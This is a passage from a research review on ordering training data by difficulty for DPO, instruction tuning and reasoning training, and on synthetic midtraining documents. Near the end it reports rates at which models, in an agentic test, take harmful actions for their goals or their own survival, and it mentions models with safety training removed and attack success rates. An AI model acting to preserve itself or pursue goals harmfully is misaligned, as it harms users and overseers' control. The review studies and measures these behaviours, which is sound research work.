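The order of the datasets added 1.75 points, mostly from TruthfulQA, while replacing the reference model brought no benefit by itself. However, the comparison covers one model and one pair of datasets, which differ in more than difficulty. The best run also ended with a long stage of training on UltraFeedback alone, which may help for other reasons. Kim and colleagues did not report a run with the datasets in reverse order, which would have been a useful comparison.

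### A curriculum for safety

Kumar and colleagues designed a more thorough test for safety training. They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge every response in two standard datasets, and kept only the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. The model judged most of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. In HH-RLHF, from the project by Bai and colleagues, it judged 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. HH-RLHF's labels often record which response was more helpful. In one pair, a refusal to give out a senator's home address lost to a reply that began with "Sure". The filtering left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs, made up of 16% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 8% of HH-RLHF.

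After this cleaning, one response in every pair was safe and the other was not, so in principle the better answer was always clear. Kumar and colleagues defined difficulty by how the model behaved before safety training. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer, and a small encoder turned the answer and the two responses in the pair into vectors. The score was

m = cos(model's answer, safe response) − cos(model's answer, unsafe response)

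where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.3 to the unsafe one, m is 0.5 and the pair is easy. If the similarities are the other way round, m is −0.5 and the pair is hard. Unlike the ranks in Curri-DPO, these scores allow comparisons between prompts, so a hard pair from one prompt can't end up in an earlier stage than an easier pair from another. But each score depends on a single random answer from the model, and the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens of a text.

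The full method divides the sorted pairs into three equal groups and trains on one group per stage, replacing the reference model between stages. Within a stage, it starts with the easiest pairs and gradually lets in harder ones. At step t of T, the model trains on pairs drawn from the easiest share c of the group:

c(t) = √( (1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀² ), with c₀ = 0.01

Half of the group is available after a quarter of the stage, and 90% after about four fifths.

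Kumar and colleagues compared this method with four others on Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. They used versions of these models whose safety training other people had removed, and ran each method with three random seeds. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses, averaged over three benchmarks of harmful requests.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
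| No safety training | 92.2% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Standard DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Full method | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The version of Curri-DPO in this comparison also used three stages, with a new reference model for each, but shuffled the pairs within each stage. It did about as well as the fixed order, which used one stage and kept the original reference model. The growing pool brought the largest improvement of any single component, mainly on Qwen. Adding stages and new reference models to it brought another 4 points. This gain is less certain, because results on individual benchmarks often varied by 2 to 5 points between seeds.

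The full method also lowered the success rate of attacks meant to extract harmful answers, from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9% across five kinds of attack. Accuracy on MMLU was 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard DPO, and the models almost never refused harmless requests.

Accuracy on held-out preference pairs barely reflected these differences. On Qwen, Curri-DPO ranked 89.2% of the pairs correctly and the full method 88.8%. Choosing between them by accuracy would have favored Curri-DPO, even though its harmful response rate was 34.1%, compared with 13.3% for the full method.

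### How much data did the curriculum save?

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the method needs fewer pairs by removing a random quarter or half of the pairs from each difficulty group and training Llama and Qwen on the rest. On every benchmark, the full method trained on three quarters of the data beat standard DPO trained on all of it. With half the data, the result depended on the model.

| Training | Llama | Qwen |
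|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
| Full method, half of the pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Full method, three quarters | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Full method, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

These are mean harmful response rates from single runs on a slightly different split of the data. Qwen's rate was 4.0% here but 13.3% in the main experiment, so small differences here mean little. Kumar and colleagues also did not include results for standard DPO with half or three quarters of the pairs. Under the full method, Llama did about as well with half of the pairs as with all of them, but it might have done so under standard DPO too. The results show that the curriculum can make up for some missing data, but not that it uses each pair more efficiently.

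They then repeated the comparison with 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, a larger and noisier safety dataset. The full method lowered the harmful response rate from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen and from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. Using only half of these pairs lowered Qwen's rate to 24.4%.

For Llama, the choice of dataset mattered far more than the order. After standard DPO, Llama had a harmful response rate of 72.2% when trained on BeaverTails and 23.6% when trained on the cleaned dataset, which has about a quarter as many pairs. The full method on BeaverTails also did much worse than standard DPO on the cleaned pairs. The datasets differ in variety as well as noise, since BeaverTails supplied about ten pairs for each of its 4,617 prompts. But a developer with limited time would do better to check the labels before sorting the pairs.

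### Other explanations for the safety gains

Part of the benefit of the growing pool may come from how often the model trains on each pair. Easy pairs are available from early in the stage, while hard pairs are added only near the end, when the pool is largest. If every batch is a random draw from the available pairs, a pair with difficulty rank d, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, appears about 2(1 − d) times as often as it would in ordinary training. Over the equivalent of five passes through the data in one stage, a pair in the easiest tenth appears 9.5 times on average, and one in the hardest tenth appears 0.5 times, so many of the hardest pairs never appear.

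The growing pool therefore mildly filters the pairs as well as ordering them. The fixed order does not filter them, which could explain why it helped much less. To separate the two effects, researchers could draw the pairs in random order but with the same frequencies as in the growing pool. Kumar and colleagues did not try this, nor did they combine staged reference updates with a random order, as Kim and colleagues had done.

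The looser restraint on the model is another possible explanation. Kumar and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for every method, but training in three stages and updating the reference model between them can have an effect similar to dividing β by up to three. Several of their measurements fit this explanation. In all three models, the average gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses was about 2.5 times as large under the full method as under standard DPO. The full method also made tokens less likely throughout unsafe responses, and between the 20th and 100th tokens this suppression was 2.7 times as strong as under standard DPO.

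Kumar and colleagues see the second result as evidence of deeper safety training, and it probably helps against attacks that force a model to begin its response with a harmful sentence. A smaller β might have the same effect without any stages. But loosening the restraint can't explain everything, because Curri-DPO loosened it in the same way and did much worse than the full method, while the growing pool helped considerably with the original reference model still in place.

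The settings may also have favoured the curriculum. Kumar and colleagues used the same learning rate and β for all methods, so they did not choose these settings separately for standard DPO. They chose the number of stages on separate validation data, which is good practice, and shortened the stages for Yi after the full method slightly reduced the quality of its answers.

The possible gain is small for developers whose models already refuse most harmful requests. When Kumar and colleagues started from the original models, with their safety training intact, the average harmful response rate was 2.1% after standard DPO and 1.3% after the full method. Much of the reduction came from one benchmark on Llama, where the rate fell from 6.7% to 3.8%. These results also come from single runs.

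The training method also limits the conclusions. In every run, Kumar and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and kept the original weights fixed. Training all the weights would give the model more freedom to overwrite what it learned from the easy pairs. They did not test this, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

The advantage did grow with model size among the Qwen models. The full method lowered the harmful response rate by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. However, one developer had removed the safety training from the two smaller models and another had removed it from the largest, so differences in how they removed it may partly explain the trend. Each method was also run only once at each size.

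GPT-4o-mini was used first to choose which pairs to keep for training and then to judge which responses were harmful. Two of the researchers checked its judgments by labelling 200 responses without knowing which model had written them, and its labels matched theirs on 93%. Nearly all the errors were unsafe responses labelled safe. The researchers considered 13 of the 100 responses in its "safe" group unsafe.

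Kumar and colleagues argue that their comparison is conservative because the judge misses more harmful responses from methods that produce more of them. That is correct if the judge misses the same share of each method's harmful responses. If instead 13% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong for every method, the true rates of harmful responses would be about 33% for standard DPO and 22% for the full method, and the full method's advantage would shrink slightly. The real share of wrong "safe" verdicts is probably lower, since the sample included models without any safety training, whose answers are usually harmful. The full method has the lower harm rate in either case, but its 9.9% is probably an underestimate.

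The method also helped on topics with little training data. For kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, the harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. For more common kinds, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. The drop was larger in percentage points for the rare kinds, but both rates fell by about three quarters, so the method seems to reduce rare and common harms about equally in relative terms.

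### Should developers discard the hard pairs?

If the growing pool helps partly by leaving out hard pairs, a developer could delete them. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends this, arguing that some pairs are too difficult for a given model and make it worse no matter when they appear in training.

They measure difficulty by splitting the dataset in half, training a model on each half with DPO, and computing its loss on the half it hasn't seen. They do this for three different splits and average the losses for each pair. A high average means that models trained on similar data did not learn to rank the pair correctly. The average had a correlation of about 0.93, in each of the four models they tested, with the number of training steps the model needed before it ranked a pair correctly and kept doing so.

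Gao and colleagues then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, cleaner collection from the company Argilla. They compared training on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50 or 60% in random order. Training on only the easy pairs worked best, and their order hardly mattered. When the sorted runs went on to the hard pairs, performance fell. With UltraFeedback, hard pairs lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points. On this evidence, a curriculum helps by leaving out the hard pairs, and a final stage of hard pairs does harm.

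Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by J. Kim and J. Lee that also found no clear benefit from ordering, in that case by prompt length or by the model's attention scores. They also point out that Curri-DPO, which did succeed, used extra pairs per prompt and changing reference models as well as ordering.

Gao and colleagues tested three other reasons why hard pairs might do harm, using one model and the Argilla data. Performance still declined when they mixed random pairs into every batch so that the model kept training on easy ones, when they changed the learning rate, and when they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. They concluded from the last test that wrong labels are not the main cause.

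The last test counts only against the idea that most hard pairs have wrong labels; a large minority still could. If a third of the labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make two thirds wrong. Labelling errors would also produce pairs that contradict what a model has learned from similar data. The decline was smaller on the cleaner dataset, which suggests that errors play some part.

The best share of pairs to keep also seems to depend on model size. With Qwen2.5 models and the Argilla data, it was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. There may therefore be less reason to discard pairs when training today's much larger models, but the trend comes from too few sizes to extend with much confidence. A smaller model's ranking can also be used to select pairs for a larger model, though the larger model did slightly better with its own ranking.

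Gao and colleagues used their findings to design Selective DPO, which keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trains on it from easy to hard. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, it raised Mistral-7B's win rate from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9%, and Llama-3-8B's from 15.5% to 25.3%. Some of this improvement came from longer answers. After correcting for length, the gains were 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama.

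Discarding half of the data also lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, the school maths test. The score was 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Maths problems are common among the hard pairs, and the model also often gave the right answer in a conversational form that the test did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models showed no comparable drop.

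### Imitation instead of comparison

Pang and colleagues accept that hard pairs harm DPO training but think developers can use them in another way. They first trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with different rating margins, and the set with the widest margins gave the best results.

The proposed cause is an effect called likelihood displacement. DPO rewards a larger gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and that gap can grow even when both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls further. When the two responses are nearly the same, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. SFT on the preferred response avoids this because it directly trains the model to make that response more likely.

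Their method, MixDPO, trains the model in two stages. The first uses DPO on the pairs with a margin of at least half a point, ordered from widest to narrowest. The second uses SFT on the preferred responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length correction, win rates on Arena-Hard, and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | AlpacaEval, corrected | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
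|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 54.0% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 30.5% |
| Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 28.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 38.5% |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval with both models, and it avoided the loss in maths that DPO caused in Mistral. On Arena-Hard, whose prompts are more demanding, it made Llama worse. Selective DPO's length-corrected advantage over ordinary DPO disappeared in this comparison. Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge and Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, so which method looks better may depend on the judge.

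The benefit of SFT depends heavily on using it for only a few pairs. When the threshold rose from half a point to one point, Llama's corrected win rate fell from 14.4% to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO. At one and a half points, about half the dataset went to SFT and the rate was 3.8%. SFT on all the preferred responses, with no DPO, gave rates below 3% for both models.

The method also depends on identifying the hard pairs accurately. In one test, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, so that SFT used the wrong group. The corrected win rate fell to 8.7% and the plain one to 30.3%, almost exactly the results of Selective DPO, which deletes the hard pairs. The swap therefore removed the method's whole advantage over deletion, though Pang and colleagues present the result as a sign of robustness because the method was still competitive. Ratings from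 language models could easily misplace that many pairs.

Other measures of difficulty did not work as well. Choosing the hard pairs by a preference model's scores gave a corrected win rate of 7.1%, and choosing them by the distance between the two responses' embeddings gave 8.8%. That distance tended to be larger when the rating margin was smaller. Results for one definition of a hard pair may therefore not hold for another, and the safety curriculum used yet another definition.

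Pang and colleagues also found that sorting the pairs helped before they changed the loss, which seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. The learning rate may explain the difference. Pang and colleagues used a cosine schedule, and if it fell to zero over a single sorted run, the hardest 12% of the pairs, which came last, received only about 0.3% of the run's total learning rate. Sorting would then be close to deleting those pairs, and it could improve the model for the same reason Selective DPO does, even if an easy-to-hard order has no benefit of its own.

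The two projects agree more than their titles suggest. Both found that DPO on the hardest pairs is harmful, and Gao and colleagues themselves propose adding an SFT loss to protect skills such as maths. A developer using DPO on a dataset like UltraFeedback has good reason to leave the hardest tenth of pairs out of the DPO stage. They can try using those pairs for SFT instead if the benchmarks they care about include both casual prompts and long or technical ones.

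That advice applies to cheap labels. Language models supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback and the Argilla collection, and such ratings are least reliable when two answers are nearly equal in quality. Neither project paid skilled people to label the subtle pairs and then saved those pairs for a final stage, so the harm they found may come from poor labels rather than from the difficulty of the comparisons.

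## Does easy-to-hard order help instruction tuning and reasoning training?

Sorting examples from easy to hard has helped in some instruction-tuning experiments, but it did no better than random order in the best-controlled tests on reasoning. Even in the main success, much of the gain came from the hardest examples, which helped the model even without training on the easier ones first.

### Three stages of instructions

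Instruction tuning is SFT on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. Pang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Phased Instruction Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, tried a curriculum on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 such examples written by an OpenAI model. GPT-4 rated the difficulty of each example from 1 to 5. The researchers split the ratings at 1.5 and 3.5, which gave 30,300 easy examples, 14,700 medium and 6,800 hard. They then trained on the three sets in that order, with the same settings each time.

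The baseline was a second copy of each model, trained on all of Alpaca at once. GPT-4 compared the two copies' answers to 1,047 test prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The staged copy's win rate, counting a tie as half a win, ranged from 52.8% to 57.6% across six Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The controls were more thorough than in most curriculum research. When the researchers split the examples randomly into three stages, the staged copy won only 42.0% to 49.6% of the time, so training in stages does not help by itself. They also tried the three sets in every order. The table shows win rates against the copy trained on everything at once.

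| Order of the sets | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, medium, hard | 57.3% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Medium, easy, hard | 54.6% | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| Hard, easy, medium | 52.3% | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| Easy, hard, medium | 52.1% | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Medium, hard, easy | 45.4% | 43.6% | 36.4% |
| Hard, medium, easy | 45.4% | 42.9% | 41.7% |

The last set mattered most. Models always did best when they finished on the hard examples and worst when they finished on the easy ones. The best evidence that raising difficulty gradually helps is the gap of 1.8 to 4.6 points between the top two rows.

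But the hard examples worked well without any earlier stages. Copies trained on those 6,800 examples alone beat the copies trained on all of Alpaca, with win rates of 54.4% for Llama-2 7B and 55.8% for Llama-2 13B. Training on the easier stages first raised these win rates by only 2.8 and 1.6 points, and with 1,047 prompts each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.5 points. Most of the apparent benefit of easy-to-hard order may therefore come from selecting the hard examples.

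Length may have helped too. The hard examples averaged 134 tokens and the easy ones 63, so a model that finished on the hard set probably wrote longer answers. GPT-4's preferences depend partly on length and formatting, as the WorldPM experiments showed, and these win rates aren't corrected for either.

### Puzzles with a known number of steps

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, avoided many of these complications by generating their own problems. Some were arithmetic stories in which each step uses the result of the previous one. In others, the model had to add up many people's possessions. The rest were puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They measured difficulty by the number of steps, quantities or characters, and every worked solution was correct. A curriculum ought to suit such problems, because a model that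 can solve a four-step story has to add only one step to solve a five-step one.

The researchers trained six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 billion to 9 billion parameters, to compare random order with four schedules. Two schedules used one difficulty level at a time, in either rising or falling order. The other two began with the easiest or the hardest level and gradually added the rest. Every schedule had the same number of training updates.

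The researchers used both SFT on the worked solutions and reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct final answers. For the latter, they mainly used GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to a problem and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

No schedule consistently beat random order with either kind of training. The table shows accuracy on stories with 11 to 18 steps after GRPO training on stories with 1 to 5 steps.

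| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

On the hardest addition problems, both Llama models and the smaller Qwen model scored one or two points higher with random order. The schedule barely affected the length of the models' answers. Training from hard to easy did no consistent harm, whereas finishing on the easy part of Alpaca had been the worst choice.

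These results are strong evidence against a large general benefit from sorting, but they cover small models and artificial problems. Mordig and colleagues also note that a curriculum might help a model learn faster without improving its final accuracy, and that schedules that adapt to the model could work better than fixed ones.

### Which problems count as hard?

The result of sorting also depends on the measure of difficulty. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train three models on the same 20,000 maths problems in many different orders. They compared five kinds of measure:

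- features of the problem, such as the number of reasoning steps
- how improbable the model finds its own solution
- how far the model's favourite next token is ahead of the runner-up
- how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens
- how much the correctness of its answers varies between attempts

The last measure is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It is highest for problems the model solves half the time.

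They sorted the data by each difficulty measure, both easy to hard and hard to easy, and compared the results with training on shuffled data. Sorting by number of reasoning steps gave these accuracies on GSM8K (school math problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model and test | Shuffled | Fewest steps first | Most steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 62.5% | 60.4% | 70.9% |
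| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 60.4% | 59.8% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, GSM8K | 53.5% | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 18.6% | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 18.8% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, MATH | 21.7% | 25.8% | 19.5% |

Starting with the longest problems worked best on GSM8K for all three models. On MATH, two models did best with short problems first and the third did best with shuffled data. Sorting by other measures gave different patterns. Starting with the problems whose results varied most beat the opposite order in 12 of 15 comparisons.

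Jia and colleagues conclude that no curriculum is best everywhere and that whether to start with easy or hard examples depends on the model and the task. Their more specific advice is hard to rely on because it is inconsistent. They write in the introduction that starting with hard examples often works better for harder tasks, but in their discussion of problem features they report that starting with easy ones does better on harder tests.

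Chance probably accounts for part of this variety. Each test had 512 problems, so a difference of three points between two runs means little. On ASDiv, a test of simpler word problems, 52 of the 60 sorted runs beat the shuffled run for the same model. Often both an order and its reverse beat it, so moving from easy to hard can't explain those gains. The shuffled runs may have scored low by chance, or grouping similar problems may help in any direction.

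### Why the results disagree

A test can favour a curriculum simply because the model has recently practised similar problems. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning on logic problems, training from easy to hard gave better results on hard problems, while training from hard to easy gave better results on easy ones. Neither order did as well overall as a uniform mixture. A benchmark of mostly hard problems would have made easy-to-hard training look better than it was.

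Finishing on hard problems costs little if they also keep the model good at easy ones. Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, propose a way to measure this. Let g_easy and g_hard be the gradients of the loss on easy and hard problems. A small training step on hard problems lowers the loss on easy ones by about η g_easy · g_hard, where η is the learning rate. A step on the easy problems themselves lowers it by about η g_easy · g_easy. The ratio is

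relative transfer = (g_easy · g_hard) / (g_easy · g_easy)

A value of 1 means that a training step on hard problems improves the model on easy problems as much as a step on easy problems would. A negative value means that the step on hard problems makes the model worse at easy ones.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tasks with a constant learning rate, so learning-rate decay could not have weakened the effect of the last examples. On Sudoku, where difficulty was the number of blank cells, easy-to-hard order scored 20.5% and random order 16.4%. On programming problems, easy-to-hard order scored 58.0% and random order 60.7%. On synthetic maths, both scored about 35%, and a curriculum with half of its examples drawn at random scored 39.0%. Relative transfer from the hardest level to the easier ones was high for Sudoku and much lower for the other two tasks, as the theory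 requires. The evidence is thin because the programming and maths tests had only 200 problems each, and the gap in programming is about five problems.

Ding and Ye also built a schedule that measures transfer between difficulty levels every 25 steps and trains more on the levels that improve least from training on the current one. It beat all the fixed schedules on all three tasks.

The experiments also differ in label quality. Alpaca contains invented facts, empty responses and wrong answers, so its easy and hard sets may differ in quality as well as difficulty, while the synthetic puzzles had equally reliable solutions at every level. But errors don't explain the whole Alpaca result, because the staged copy's win rate stayed above 50% on a cleaned version of the dataset. It fell from 57.3% to 53.5% for Llama-2 7B and from 57.6% to 54.0% for Llama-3 8B, though it rose from 52.8% to 57.6%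 for Llama-2 70B.

The ratings also depended on which model gave them, so a different rater would have produced quite different stages. GPT-3.5 rated 62% of Alpaca between 2.5 and 3.5, the middle of the scale, while GPT-4 rated only 13% in that range.

The length of training could also matter. When Jia and colleagues sorted problems by the model's own confidence or uncertainty, the order mainly changed how quickly the training loss fell, and the final loss was similar. An experiment that stops early could therefore show an advantage for one order that would disappear with more training.

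### Reinforcement learning and the model's current ability

In reinforcement learning, a problem can be too hard to teach the model anything. If all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, none is better than the group's average, so the problem gives no signal about correctness. The same happens if all of them are right. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems in easier forms and schedules those forms as the model improves. A curriculum has a clear purpose here, because without the easier versions the model would never earn a reward on the hard problems.

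When a dataset already covers a smooth range of difficulty, the model may learn the easier problems first even if they aren't sorted. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for problems that combine several steps. The easier problems give a useful training signal first, and learning them makes it possible to learn slightly harder ones. If the data has a large gap in difficulty, progress stalls for a long time. This implicit ordering could explain why sorting didn't improve results on the puzzles of Mordig and colleagues, whose difficulty levels rose one step at a time.

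Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested schedules that follow the model's current ability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K and ran each method with three random seeds. Some schedules used only problems that the model currently solved a certain number of times in eight attempts.

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, without sorting | 64.4% |
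| All, from easy to hard for the initial model | 65.2% |
| Only those solved 3 to 5 times in 8 | 64.5% |
| Increasingly hard, up to those solved 2 to 4 times | 65.9% |
| Increasingly hard, up to those solved 1 to 3 times | 64.1% |

The first two rows use the same problems, so they isolate the effect of order. That effect was 0.8 points, or about ten of the 1,319 test problems, and it appeared with all three seeds. The adaptive schedule did even better but lost its advantage when it moved to the hardest group.

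A fixed list also goes out of date as the model learns. Li and colleagues tracked 270 problems of medium difficulty at the start of ordinary GRPO training, and only 56 were still medium at the end. The overall ranking of problems changed much less, which may be why the fixed easy-to-hard order remained competitive.

### Does the model need hard examples at all?

If training on easy problems were enough, developers could skip the hard stage and the expensive labels it requires. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that it often was. They measured how much of a performance gap easy data recovers, much as Burns and colleagues did for weak labels:

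gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

where each term is accuracy on hard problems. "Untrained" means the pretrained model without any examples. For Llama-2 70B, giving the model eight or ten easy examples in the prompt recovered 70% to 100%, depending on the dataset and the measure of difficulty. Small amounts of fine-tuning gave similar results on most tasks.

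Larger jumps in difficulty weakened the effect. On university science questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap and examples from third grade recovered 57%. But when the researchers assumed that a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, easy data usually gave better results on hard problems for the same money. Easy data also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The researchers suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, which would make a separate hard stage largely unnecessary for such tasks.

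Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less encouraging conclusion with a different measure of difficulty. They took the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, using

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

One study estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions using a formula with the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a model and a question in place of the two responses. It sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. When the gap was large, accuracy often fell below its level before fine-tuning, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. The pattern held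 for seven Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "hard". Human measures of difficulty are often poor predictors of what is difficult for language models. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH. A set of questions that people find hard may therefore include many that are easy for a model, which would make the jump from easy to hard look smaller than it is.

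The two projects also used different baselines. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy data with training on hard data. Kordi and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and excluded cases where the training and test questions came from the same group. Their models had already been instruction-tuned, and some groups had little more than a hundred questions, so any further training may have helped little. Their results show that easy data often fails to help with much harder questions, but not how much better hard data would have done.

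The training method matters too, and Kordi and colleagues tested only SFT. GRPO on stories with at most five steps raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on stories with 11 to 18 steps from 44% to 87%, while SFT sometimes made models worse at the harder addition problems and knight puzzles. This may be because rewarding correct answers teaches a method that extends to longer problems, while copying worked solutions teaches the pattern of short ones.

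For alignment, a bigger concern is that easy examples may teach the wrong lesson. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that train a model to be truthful on easy questions, with the aim that it stays truthful on hard ones. They argue that the usual test datasets are too favorable to these methods, because truth is the most prominent feature of the data, true and false examples are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can give. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties, and no method did reliably well on any of them.

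Developers may not notice such a failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that do alignment research, where people struggle to tell good work from bad. Training on easier, related tasks might carry over to this research, but developers can only find out by judging the research itself. A developer who leaves hard examples out of training therefore still needs carefully judged ones for testing.

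## Can cheap synthetic text prepare a model for a small set of alignment examples?

Synthetic documents about how an AI should behave can change what a model learns from later examples, especially when those examples have more than one possible explanation. But the effect is fragile. In one large test, 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse it, and in a reasoning model at OpenAI it had mostly disappeared by the end of training.

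The method starts with a short description of the intended behaviour. Language models use it to generate thousands or millions of documents, such as news reports, office memos and stories, and the developer trains the target model on these during pretraining or midtraining. The developer then applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, example conversations where the assistant behaves as intended.

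Forum votes and weak labels are rougher versions of the second-stage data, so they give the model more examples of the same kind. The synthetic documents, which contain no conversations with an assistant, are meant to teach the model what the later examples mean, so that it generalizes correctly from a few of them.

### Examples with two explanations

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. Another described clerks who follow a charter that shares out the work by giving priority to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 8,192 examples that showed which crew to pick but not why. In each example, the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice.

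On new voyages where the two rules conflicted, the rule the model followed depended on which documents it had trained on. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens about the charter. When trained instead on the same amount of text about profit, it picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. In a smaller test on Gemma 3 12B, a model trained on 50 million tokens about the charter followed it 65% of the time, compared with 22% for a control trained on unrelated text. The documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount the researchers tried.

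A simplified calculation shows why this can work. If the model were weighing two explanations of the examples, then

odds after the examples = odds after the documents × P(examples | charter) / P(examples | profit)

Examples that both rules predict equally well don't change the odds set by the documents, even if there are 8,192 of them. A few examples that the rules predict differently can reverse those odds. Suppose the documents make the charter 1,000 times as likely as profit, and a clerk following either rule breaks it one time in a hundred. Each example of a clerk choosing profit over the charter then divides the odds by 99, so after two of them profit is about ten times as likely as the charter. Real models don't update this neatly, but the calculation suggests that documents matter most when the examples are ambiguous.

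About half of the documents, however, went beyond explanation and worked through a particular case to a decision. When Baines and colleagues removed these from the Gemma 12B documents and kept only general descriptions, the model followed the charter 37% of the time instead of 65%. Much of the benefit therefore came from text that closely resembles demonstrations.

The same researchers also re-measured models from Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues published in 2026. Its documents discuss a specification of how the model should behave, and its second stage has 9,963 examples with reasoning. The test gives the model a task to carry out as an agent and a chance to do something harmful for the sake of its goal or its own survival. The table shows how often the models did so.

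| Model | Baseline | Examples only | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 67.4% | 47.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 | 50.9% | 14.0% | 10.7% |

This comparison shows developers what the documents add, because the second stage is the same with and without them. The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5 but a small one to Qwen3, which learned most of the intended behaviour from the examples alone.

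### Contradictions and gaps in the examples

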